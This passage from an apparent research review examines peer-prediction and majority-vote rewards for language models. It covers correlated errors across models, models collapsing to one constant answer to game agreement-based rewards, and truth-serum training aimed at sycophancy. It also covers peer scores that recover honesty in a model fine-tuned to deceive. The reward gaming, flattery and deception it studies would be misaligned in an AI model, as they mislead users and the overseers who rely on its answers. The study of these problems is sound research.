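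The researchers then gave models a task with no correct answer. They showed them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for how often each model uses each letter and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The most similar pair reached 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain that, but perhaps both models reacted to the same characters in the string.

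Peer prediction would reward this agreement whatever its cause. If the four letters are equally common, a kappa of 0.35 means that two models match 51 percent of the time instead of the 25 percent expected by chance. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they would earn 0.26 per question, about five times what honest respondents earn in the two-answer example.

An earlier and larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more plausible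 than others, but a score based on agreement rewards a shared mistake whatever its cause.

Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more when wrong, even after controlling for a shared developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. After correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, it still found that more capable models made more similar errors. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. But the two studies drew partly on the same public leaderboard, and neither covers the models of late 2026.

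Kim and colleagues also show that using one model's answers as the answer key overrates models less accurate than that one, because the mistakes they share with it count as correct, and underrates models that are more accurate. A model trained against such a peer would lose reward on the questions that it answered correctly and the peer got wrong.

### What 125 votes are worth

A formula from survey statistics puts a number on the loss. Suppose *n* answers have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n* times the variance of one error. With independent answers it would be 1/*n*. The *n* answers are therefore worth

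*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this calculation to a 1965 work by Kish.

With *r* at 0.35, 125 votes are worth 125 / 44.4, or about 2.8.

| Correlation of errors | 5 votes are worth | 125 votes are worth | No number of votes is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 125 | – |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 9.3 | 10 |
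| 0.35 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The figure of 2.8 is only an illustration. The highest agreement between any two models in the random-string test was 0.35, and the average pair agreed less. But 25 answers from one model resemble one another much more closely than that.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between models' errors on real questions. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best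 member was right 71.8 percent of the time.

Kohli estimates that ten human votes are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on this task and two similar ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison may favor people, because Kohli drew the human votes at random from the pool of labels that also defined the correct answers. Any habits a person carried from one item to the next could not show up.

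Other panels do somewhat better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models judging pairs of responses were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, so their unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges.

### Correlated forecasts

Peer scores would be most useful in forecasting, where shared error is harder to measure than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors (stated probability minus outcome), and contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range from earlier research.

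But two forecasters' errors share the outcome even if the forecasters have nothing else in common. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes", and two people pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the truth, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's guesses have a variance of 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of

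0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

A correlation of 0.77 therefore can't show that the three models reason alike, and the human range may be based on a different kind of error. Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by averages of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing the forecasts themselves. It starts from the identity that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. If two models forecast 0.6 and 0.8 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The variance is 0.01, and the average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. If both models had given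 the same forecast, averaging would not have reduced the error.

On 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, several leading models gave very similar forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best team took two from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50 percent scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, so its value came from how its forecasts differed from the other models'. The researchers chose the best team using the same questions on which they scored it and gave no margins of error, so the exact figures may not hold for other questions.

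These systems are much better informed than the coin-tossing forecasters of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. ForecastBench's organisers also judge that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters. AI forecasts now contain plenty of evidence for a peer-based score to use.

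But the whole population of bots isn't necessarily a good peer group. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. Choosing the right bots mattered far more than adding more of them, and an organiser needs outcomes to know which ones to choose.

### Making the peers differ

Changing how the judges are prompted or sampled does little to reduce correlated error. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, and the nine judges were still worth only 2.15 to 2.17 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step before answering reduced this to 1.94. Using models from different companies may help a little, but it doesn't solve the problem. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from two developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, however, two judges that differed only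 in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models.

Different training looks more promising. The two most valuable members of Aitchison and colleagues' team of models were Grok 4, whose training the researchers suspect was unusual, and the model that had been trained on forecasting questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained one model on another's labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the student improved more when its mistakes initially differed from its teacher's. But developers mostly train on the same internet data, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues warn that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes differ.

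The kind of answer also matters, because numerical estimates can be wrong in either direction, so their errors can cancel. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, asked three models to estimate weights and prices from photographs. The median of the models' answers beat 68 percent of individual guesses on average, while varying the temperature added no significant benefit. For one photograph, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it. These results suggest that yes/no questions are not the most favourable setting for polling, contrary to Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* finds that shared errors also limit the gains from combining rough numerical estimates.

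An organiser who has only one model could give each copy different evidence. Suppose nine copies each read a separate article, and each article points to the right answer with probability 0.7. If the articles' errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if all nine copies read the same article. Now suppose that on one question in ten the model has a misconception that makes it draw the opposite conclusion from every article. The majority will then be right 82 percent of the time, and even a thousand copies could not exceed 90 percent. Separate evidence helps with errors in the articles but not with errors the model makes in interpreting them. None of the experiments described here tested this remedy directly.

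Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would do better, but the formula gives some idea. Suppose the errors of five models have a correlation of 0.39 with one another, and those of five people 0.15. If the correlation between a person and a model is 0.1, the ten votes are equivalent to 3.9 independent ones. If it is 0.3, they are equivalent to 2.8, not much better than the 2.2 for ten models. The result depends on how far models have inherited human mistakes. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters and models had similar biases across five subject areas, though five points are too few to settle the question. The panel would also be less mixed than it looks if people consulted a model before answering.

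Better ways of combining votes can help to some extent. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proposes rules that exploit the correlations between models' answers, including Inverse Surprising Popularity, and reports that they consistently beat a majority vote. Kohli, however, tried three established alternatives to majority voting and found that the stable ones recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with weights set using the correct answers. Douven (2026) had more success with forecasts. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, methods that learned from outcomes how to combine 15 models beat each of those models on 254 prediction-market questions. However, some models may have seen the answers in training, and the methods need resolved questions to learn from.

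Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted consensus as a warning, to decide which questions need a search, a tool or a human check. But in Kohli's data, the nine judges were right on 91 percent of the items on which they all agreed and 63 percent of the rest, so a checker with limited time would find more errors by starting with the disagreements. The checker would still have to sample some unanimous answers, because no one can tell from the votes alone which 9 percent are wrong.

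## A truth serum as the reward for fine-tuning one model

The studies in the previous section used agreement to choose among answers that language models had already given. A developer can also train a model on agreement, by sampling many answers to the same question and rewarding each one by how it compares with the rest. The peers are then copies of a single model and share its knowledge and blind spots. Researchers have tried this with a majority vote and, in 2026, with the Bayesian truth serum.

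### Paying a model to agree with itself

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. A sampled answer earns 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Because nobody has to supply correct answers, the model can train on the test questions themselves. The reward is the same as output agreement in the labelling game, except that an answer has to match the majority's answer instead of a partner's.

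The results on mathematics were impressive. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of correct answers changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC, an easier competition | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500, competition-style problems | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 29.1% | 27.7% |

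On every test, a single answer from the trained model was right more often than the majority vote of 64 answers from the original model, so the model had learned more than to give the answer it would have chosen by voting.

Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to what they call lucky hits, where a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of zero because it differs from the answer chosen by the vote, even though that answer is also wrong. Lucky hits are common because a model's wrong answers to a mathematics problem are usually scattered. As a result, 92 percent of the rewards on AIME 2024 were initially correct, although the vote found the right answer to only 37 percent of the questions.

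The 92 percent figure overstates how good the rewards are. Suppose that 11 of the 64 samples give the most common answer, which is wrong, 5 give the right answer and 48 are scattered among other wrong answers. Three-quarters of the rewards are then correct, but every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. *TRUER* (2026) audited this kind of training on MATH-500 and found that rewards for wrong answers made up 82 percent of the remaining reward errors in the final stage. Many forecasting questions can only be answered yes or no, and on those every reward is wrong whenever the majority is wrong.

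### Collapse into one answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used the majority reward to train for longer and on larger sets of problems. On two of their three sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. On the third, which contains 17,398 mostly difficult problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply while the reward jumped. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

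Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question is the best possible policy under the reward. The model's answers then always agree, and training will favour this policy once it is easier to learn than mathematics.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of this that ignorance doesn't explain. After 846 steps of training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B answered "0" both to a question about a sugar solution and to one about the top speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning reached the correct answer each time, but it gave "0" as its final answer, as did all the other samples, and received the full reward.

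Theory predicts both stages of the collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single question, the majority reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is true. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) adds that because the same parameters produce the answers to every question, this pressure eventually leads to one answer for all of them. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained on mathematics.

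Other rewards share this problem with the majority vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards that come entirely from the model, including some based on its confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell under all of them. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on what the model had already learned before this training, and less on the details of the method.

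Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Stopping at the peak works, but finding the peak takes some questions with known answers, about 1 percent of the set in their test. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably. They also took the answer key from the original model and never updated it. This kept training stable because the target no longer moved towards the model, which is also why a fixed panel limited the drift in reciprocal scoring. But a fixed key preserves the original model's mistakes. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this kind of training as a race between the leading answers and lists other remedies, such as using software tools to check answers before the vote.

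Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the vote's error into chance variation, which shrinks with more samples, and the bias of the model's majority answer, which they note generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

### Wrong votes that cancel

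A majority reward can correct a model's mistakes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that wrong majorities on new problems turned into right ones about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. The correction comes from the rewards on other questions. A training step combines the rewards from a whole batch, and a question's own reward accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and they estimate that the step still made the right answer more likely on 82 percent of them.

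This works because mistakes in mathematics mostly differ from problem to problem, so their effects cancel while the effects of the correct votes add up. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting rewards that were based on correct answers. Reversing up to 30 percent of them at random left the direction of training unchanged. Reversing the same proportion by a single rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, changed the direction of training, and larger batches could not correct this.

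They therefore expect majority rewards to fail on widely held misconceptions. The same should apply to forecasting, where models often err in the same direction. In Spiro's comparison, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes". If a model leans towards "yes", its wrong votes would reinforce one another instead of cancelling out.

### Sixty-four samples as survey respondents

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, replaced the majority vote with the Bayesian truth serum (BTS). They wanted to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They wrote 1,000 true/false questions with ChatGPT's help and paired each with a remark from a user. In one example, the question is whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the user says, "I am from Erdenet and Erdenet is the capital."

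The model sees a training question and the remark, then writes 64 responses. Each contains an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The researchers score the responses with BTS, as if 64 people had filled in a survey, and weight the information score and the prediction score equally. They use these scores as rewards in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method that, like the forecasting training described earlier, favours responses that score above their group's average.

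Suppose that 75 percent of the responses say "true" and all of them predict 60 percent. Under BTS, saying "true" then earns 0.17 in total and saying "false" earns −0.52, so training favours "true", as it would with a majority-vote reward. The two rewards favour different answers when a minority answer is more common than predicted. If 30 percent say "true" and all predict 25 percent, BTS favours "true" and the majority vote favours "false". In principle, BTS can therefore reward honest responses even when most of the group flatters the user.

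This depends on the predictions being reasonably accurate, and at first they often aren't. Mytsyk and colleagues print three responses from one training group to the question about Mongolia. In all three, the model reasons that Ulaanbaatar is the capital and then answers "false", in line with the user's remark. It predicts that 95, 50 and 95 percent of people would say "true". If these three were the whole group, they would all earn the same high information score, 2.23, because "false" was far more common than predicted. Only their prediction scores would differ, bringing the total to 1.54 for the response that predicted 50 percent and −0.77 for each of the other two. Training would therefore improve the predictions without changing the answers.

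Mytsyk and colleagues expected this. They argue that the predictions have to improve before the scores can separate honest answers from flattering ones, and that sycophancy may rise until then. It rose early in training in four of the five runs that used BTS scores on these questions, although these were single runs, so the rise could be due to chance.

The prompt's wording probably makes the predictions worse. It asks what percentage of people on Earth would say "true", but the score compares the prediction with the model's own 64 answers. The prediction that 95 percent of people would name Ulaanbaatar may have been fair for people who know some geography, but it was very inaccurate for the model's answers, because the model had given in to the user in every sample.

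### Three theorems and their gaps

To apply the theory of BTS, Mytsyk and colleagues treat each response as a respondent with a private signal, drawn at random from the model's underlying belief. An honest response reports its signal, and a sycophantic one repeats the user's view. They prove three results:

1. Whatever answer a response gives, it earns most on average by predicting the group's answers as well as it can. A response that maximises its score can therefore distort only its answer.
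2. A sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one, whether the rest of the group is honest or partly sycophantic.
3. If all the responses follow the same rule for turning signals into answers, no such rule gives them a higher information score than honesty does.

The second and third results hold in the limit of an infinitely large group. The experiments used 64 responses, and the number needed depends on an unknown prior.

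The theorems also rank rewards without showing where training will end up, and Mytsyk and colleagues say they have not proved that training reduces sycophancy. The ranking holds only on average over questions, and flattery scores higher than honesty on some of them. In their example, 90 percent of the model's honest answers would match the user's view, but the responses predict that only about 50 percent will. Always agreeing with the user then gets an information score of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for honesty. They consider this the least harmful exception, because the model mostly believes what the user said.

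As with earlier mechanisms, a group that inverts all its answers earns as much as an honest one. Mytsyk and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce this, because the model starts out mostly honest and any mixture of honest and inverted answers earns less. A more realistic danger is that all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with certainty. They then all score zero, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Although the reward does not push a model toward a constant answer, it cannot train the model to stop giving one.

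### Less flattery in one model

Most of the experiments used SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others, asking each test question with and without the user's remark. In the tests they used both an ordinary prompt and the training prompt, which adds a request for a prediction.

| | Ordinary prompt: before | After | Training prompt: before | After |
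|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed with the remark | 23% | 4% | 26% | 7% |
| Accuracy with the remark | 80% | 93% | 73% | 93% |
| Accuracy without the remark | 97% | 95% | 92% | 92% |

This is a large improvement for a reward that never uses a correct answer. Fine-tuning on examples with correct answers did slightly better, leaving 1 percent of answers changed under the ordinary prompt, and took about one-eightieth of the computation. Most of the extra computation comes from writing 64 responses to every question, since GRPO with a reward for correct answers used nearly three-quarters as much as BTS. The method therefore makes sense only when correct answers are scarce and computing power is plentiful.

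The effect was much weaker in other models. On the same true/false test, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B showed no significant fall in sycophancy under either prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, all three changed their answers slightly more often after training. Qwen3 had little room to improve, because it had changed only 10 percent of its answers before training.

Phi-3-mini improved, but late in training it began to give the same answer with and without the remark, which produced a perfect sycophancy score and useless answers. The researchers chose an earlier version based on its accuracy, so this run still relied on correct answers, which they needed to measure accuracy.

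All five models improved on a test with longer conversations, in which a user objected four times and the researchers counted how many turns the model held its position. SmolLM3's average rose from 2.8 turns out of five to 3.6, and the overall gain was significant for three of the five. But in two of the three types of conversation, a model could get full marks by always giving the same answer. The third type prevents this by varying which option is correct, so a constant answer would average about 2.5 turns. SmolLM3 averaged 2.9 there and Phi-3 averaged 3.0, only slightly better than a constant answer would do.

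The researchers ran each experiment with only one random seed, and all five models are tiny by the standards of late 2026. The results show that the reward can work, but they are little evidence of how reliably it does.

### Which part of the reward does the work

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3 with parts of the BTS score and with other rewards. The table shows changes in percentage points under the ordinary prompt.

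| Reward | Answers that changed with the remark | Accuracy with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Full BTS score | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Robust BTS | +11 | −13 |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |

The information score is the part of the truth serum that rewards surprisingly common answers. When it was the only reward, SmolLM3 ended up giving the same answer to every question under the training prompt, with an accuracy of 49 percent. Without a reward for accurate predictions, the predictions can fall behind the answers, and a popular answer then scores higher as it spreads. If the responses keep predicting 60 percent "true" while the actual share grows from 75 to 95 percent, the score for "true" rises from 0.22 to 0.46 and the score for "false"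 falls from −0.47 to −2.08. The information score then rewards the majority answer, as a majority vote does, and leads to the same result.

The prediction score alone worked almost as well as the full score, although it ignores the response's own answer. The theory doesn't explain this. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may be responsible, because it includes a statement that the model will be rewarded for answers that are more common than expected. They also suggest that responses with the majority answer may contain better predictions. That would be the false consensus effect again. Responses with the answer "true" probably predict more "true" answers than responses with the answer "false", so their predictions are closer when "true" is in the majority. If so, the prediction score also partly rewards agreement with the majority.

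Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether a plain majority vote also reduces sycophancy. SmolLM3 answered 80 percent of the test questions correctly despite the user's remark, so the majority of its samples was probably right on most of the training questions. A majority vote might therefore have achieved much of the same improvement, at least until the model collapsed.

Robust BTS failed in both versions, although it has a stronger guarantee that also covers small groups. Peer Truth Serum worked despite a weaker guarantee. It requires no predictions and rewards a response for matching a peer, with a larger reward if the model has rarely given that answer to that question before. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that a reward reduces sycophancy only if it is larger for rare answers, and that this is why BTS and Peer Truth Serum work.

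A problem with this explanation is that, on a yes/no question, Robust BTS also gives the higher expected score to whichever answer is more common than predicted. In the example, where 75 percent answer "true" and the prediction is 60 percent, "true" scores 0.12 more than "false" on average. But each score depends on a single peer, so a response of "true" gets 0.96 if the peer agrees and 0.36 if the peer disagrees. Chance could easily hide the average difference of 0.12. Mytsyk and colleagues mention noise as a possible cause of the failure, but it may not be the only one, since Peer Truth Serum also compares each response with one peer. Four mechanisms tested on one dataset can't settle the question, but the results show that a mechanism with a stronger equilibrium proof isn't necessarily a better training reward.

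### What the model believes and what is true

The theorems compare a response's answer with the model's belief, not with the facts. Suppose the right answer is "false" but the model has learned a misconception, so it answers "true" in 70 percent of its honest samples. The samples are independent given that belief, as the theory requires, but not given the right answer, because the same misconception affects them all.

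This group would receive the same reward as one in which "true" was right. With 64 samples, an organiser can estimate the model's leaning to within about 11 percentage points, and with 6,400 to within about one, but neither estimate shows whether the model leans the right way. Mytsyk and colleagues accept this and say the reward would preserve the error of a model whose beliefs were wrong.

The main result is consistent with that. SmolLM3 already answered 97 percent of the questions correctly under the ordinary prompt when the user made no remark. Training made it keep giving those answers under pressure. It didn't make the model more accurate without the remark, but this is a weak test because the model had only three mistakes to correct. A better test would use questions the model usually gets wrong without pressure, and check whether training changes its answers.

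The distinction matters more for forecasts than for facts that a model knows well. Suppose a model gives a 42 percent chance to a type of event that happens 30 percent of the time, and shifts its forecast by 10 points towards what the user hopes. It tells an optimist 52 percent and a sceptic 32 percent. If training removed the flattery completely, it would tell both 42 percent. The optimist's forecast would improve, but the sceptic's would get worse, because the flattery had been cancelling 10 points of the model's 12-point overestimate.

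The change would still reduce the average squared distance from the true rate, from 0.024 to 0.014. An organiser with enough resolved questions could also discover that the model's forecasts run 12 points too high and subtract the excess. That correction would remove the whole error if the model gives everyone the same forecast, but would leave 0.010 if it still flatters its users. BTS could therefore be a useful first step when outcomes are available to make the correction afterwards. For a forecast about 2100, the organiser would have to assume that the bias is the same as on questions that have already resolved.

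A forecasting model must also be able to learn from its users. The user is wrong in all six sample items that Mytsyk and colleagues list from their dataset, so a model would do well on them by ignoring everything the user says. But a user who asks whether a government will survive the year, and mentions that the finance minister resigned this morning, is providing evidence. A test of the reward for forecasting would have to include remarks like this and check that the model still responds to them.

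Rare events pose a further difficulty. If a model were asked whether humanity will die out by 2100, it would probably answer "no" in all 64 samples and predict that nearly everyone else would too. The scores would then not show whether it should put the risk at 0.1 percent or 5 percent. An organiser could ask instead whether the risk is above 1 percent, which might produce a mix of answers, but Mytsyk and colleagues didn't test questions about probabilities. Even if that worked, the answer would show only whether the model leans towards a risk above or below 1 percent.

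## Training a model on how well its answers predict other models' answers

The Bayesian truth serum depends on counting how many respondents give each answer. Counting works when models reply "true" or "false", but not when they write long arguments, which almost never match word for word. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) replace the counting with a second language model that reads the answers. An answer gets a higher reward the more it helps the second model predict what another model wrote.

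### Source, target and expert

The *source* is the model whose answer earns the score. The *target* is another model that answered the same question. The *expert* is a third model, often a much smaller one, which estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without the source's answer in view. The source earns

ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer).

Each participant serves as the source for every other participant, and its results as a source determine its score.

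In the two-answer example, an expert that knew the prior and the accuracy of the evidence would expect a "yes" from the target 38 percent of the time. A "yes" from the source raises this to 45 percent and a "no" lowers it to 34 percent. The payments are:

| | Target says "no" | Target says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Source says "no" | +0.06 | −0.12 |
| Source says "yes" | −0.12 | +0.16 |

A source with evidence for "yes" expects about +0.009 for reporting it and −0.016 for saying "no". These are the payments of the 2005 method minus a baseline that the source can't influence, so the incentive to be honest is the same as in that method. The baseline does change what a group earns by always saying "no". If the expert's predictions accounted for this behavior, they would be "no" with certainty both times, and everyone would earn zero instead of the 0.006 that honest sources average.

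The expert reads a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, that gives three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer. The program adds Bob's real answer and records the probability the expert assigns to it. It does the same with a second prompt that leaves Alice out, and neither prompt requires the expert to decide who is right.

In their slides, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and what a random person in the room would say. The right answer is four, but three is tempting. Someone who knows about the extra turn can guess that others will miss it, while someone who says three is unlikely to predict that others will say four. Qiu and colleagues argue that an informed source can likewise help the expert predict a less informed target, but not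 the reverse.

The score itself doesn't have this asymmetry. If the expert's probabilities are consistent, the score equals

ln [Pr(both answers) / (Pr(source's answer) × Pr(target's answer))],

which stays the same when source and target swap places. Two participants scored only against each other would tie on every question, however much more one of them knew. The better-informed one can pull ahead only by being a better guide to the other participants.

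### What the theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior over everybody's honest answers, though the program that calculates the scores doesn't need to know it. Under this assumption, honest answers and honest predictions are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher average score. The second result follows from the data processing inequality. Qiu and colleagues state it for experts too, but their proof covers only participants. It can't be true of experts, because an expert scores highest when everybody gives the same answer and the expert can predict it with certainty.

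The result also depends on the expert's predictions reflecting how the participants actually behave. If everyone in the two-answer example always said "no" while the expert's predictions still assumed honest reports, each participant would earn 0.06 per question, about eleven times the honest average. The earlier answers in the prompt might lead the expert to adjust its predictions, but a small model might not infer the pattern from three examples.

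The second theorem drops the shared prior. Each participant and expert now has its own, drawn independently from one population, and there are limits on how far two priors can differ and how much one answer can reveal about another. If both pools are large enough, nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying. The required size of each pool is

(16*B* / ε) × ln (*B* / ε + *k* / δ),

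where *B* is the sum of the two limits, *k* is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose a question has four options, two models' probabilities for an answer never differ by more than a factor of two, and one answer never changes the probability of another by more than a factor of two. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula requires about 1,000 participants and 1,000 experts. Even then the guarantee is weak, because lying lowers the reward by only 0.025 in the two-answer example. For written answers, *k* is astronomically large. The appendix also has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would raise the required numbers further. Smaller pools may still work, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

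As with the truth serum, both theorems concern only whether models report what they believe, so a model earns a reward for a shared mistake whenever that mistake helps predict another model's answer.

### Undoing training in deception

To test the score as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues combined standard tests such as MATH and MMLU into a set of 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They rewrote the questions to require free-form answers and used the correct answers only for checking. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. One copy was told to write false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many.

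The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question. They then trained a Llama model, which they had earlier fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers, on 120,000 of these pairs. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost. It regained less when the researchers chose the pairs by asking a model to grade each answer from 1 to 10, even when the grader was Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

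This result is encouraging for anyone who must supervise a model with a much weaker one. However, three of the four participants were honest, so when a pair contained the liar's answer, the reward usually only had to rank that answer last. The model had also known the right answers before it learned to deceive. Ordinary Llama models, which had no deception to unlearn, hardly changed under the same training. Like the truth serum in the previous section, the reward restored honesty but did not clearly add knowledge.

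The experiment put rather little optimization pressure on the score, although Qiu and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the score withstands such pressure. They fixed the pairs before training began, so the model could not try new answers and find others that the expert would score highly. Its peers also did not change during training. Majority-vote rewards collapsed only after hundreds of steps in which the model kept writing answers and learning from their scores. A fair comparison would train a model on the new score in the same way.

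### Does a weaker expert work better?

Qiu and colleagues also prompted copies of the same model to be honest or deceptive and measured how well peer scores separated the two groups. The separation improved as the expert got smaller relative to the participants. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the grader's size, but peer scores still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times the expert's size. They found the same trend with participants from three model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

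They explain this surprising pattern by comparing the expert to a juror who must predict a defendant's answer with the help of an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out the answer alone and learns little from the informant. A weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so an honest one helps a lot and a lying one does a lot of harm. For example, an honest source that raises a strong expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.8 to 0.9 scores 0.12, while one that raises a weak expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 1.10.

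The juror can't explain everything in the appendix, though. One table there gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was right:

| Size of expert or grader | Peer score | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

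With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones, so the correlation between score and correctness was negative. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong variable tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why this one was negative. A strong juror learning little from informants wouldn't explain it either, because that would move the correlation toward zero, not below it.

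A possible but untested reason is that the score rewards a source for raising the probability the expert gives to the target's answer. A strong expert already expects the right answer, so a source that gives it adds little. A source that makes a mistake may lead the expert to expect the same mistake from the target. If this raises the probability of the target's wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the source scores 1.39. Three of the four participant models in this test had 3 billion parameters or fewer and probably shared many such mistakes.

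Spotting deliberate lies is a separate task, and there the size of the expert mattered less than which model it was. Another table shows how often the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive twin. Averaged over six participant models, the figures are:

| Expert | Honest version scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 73% |
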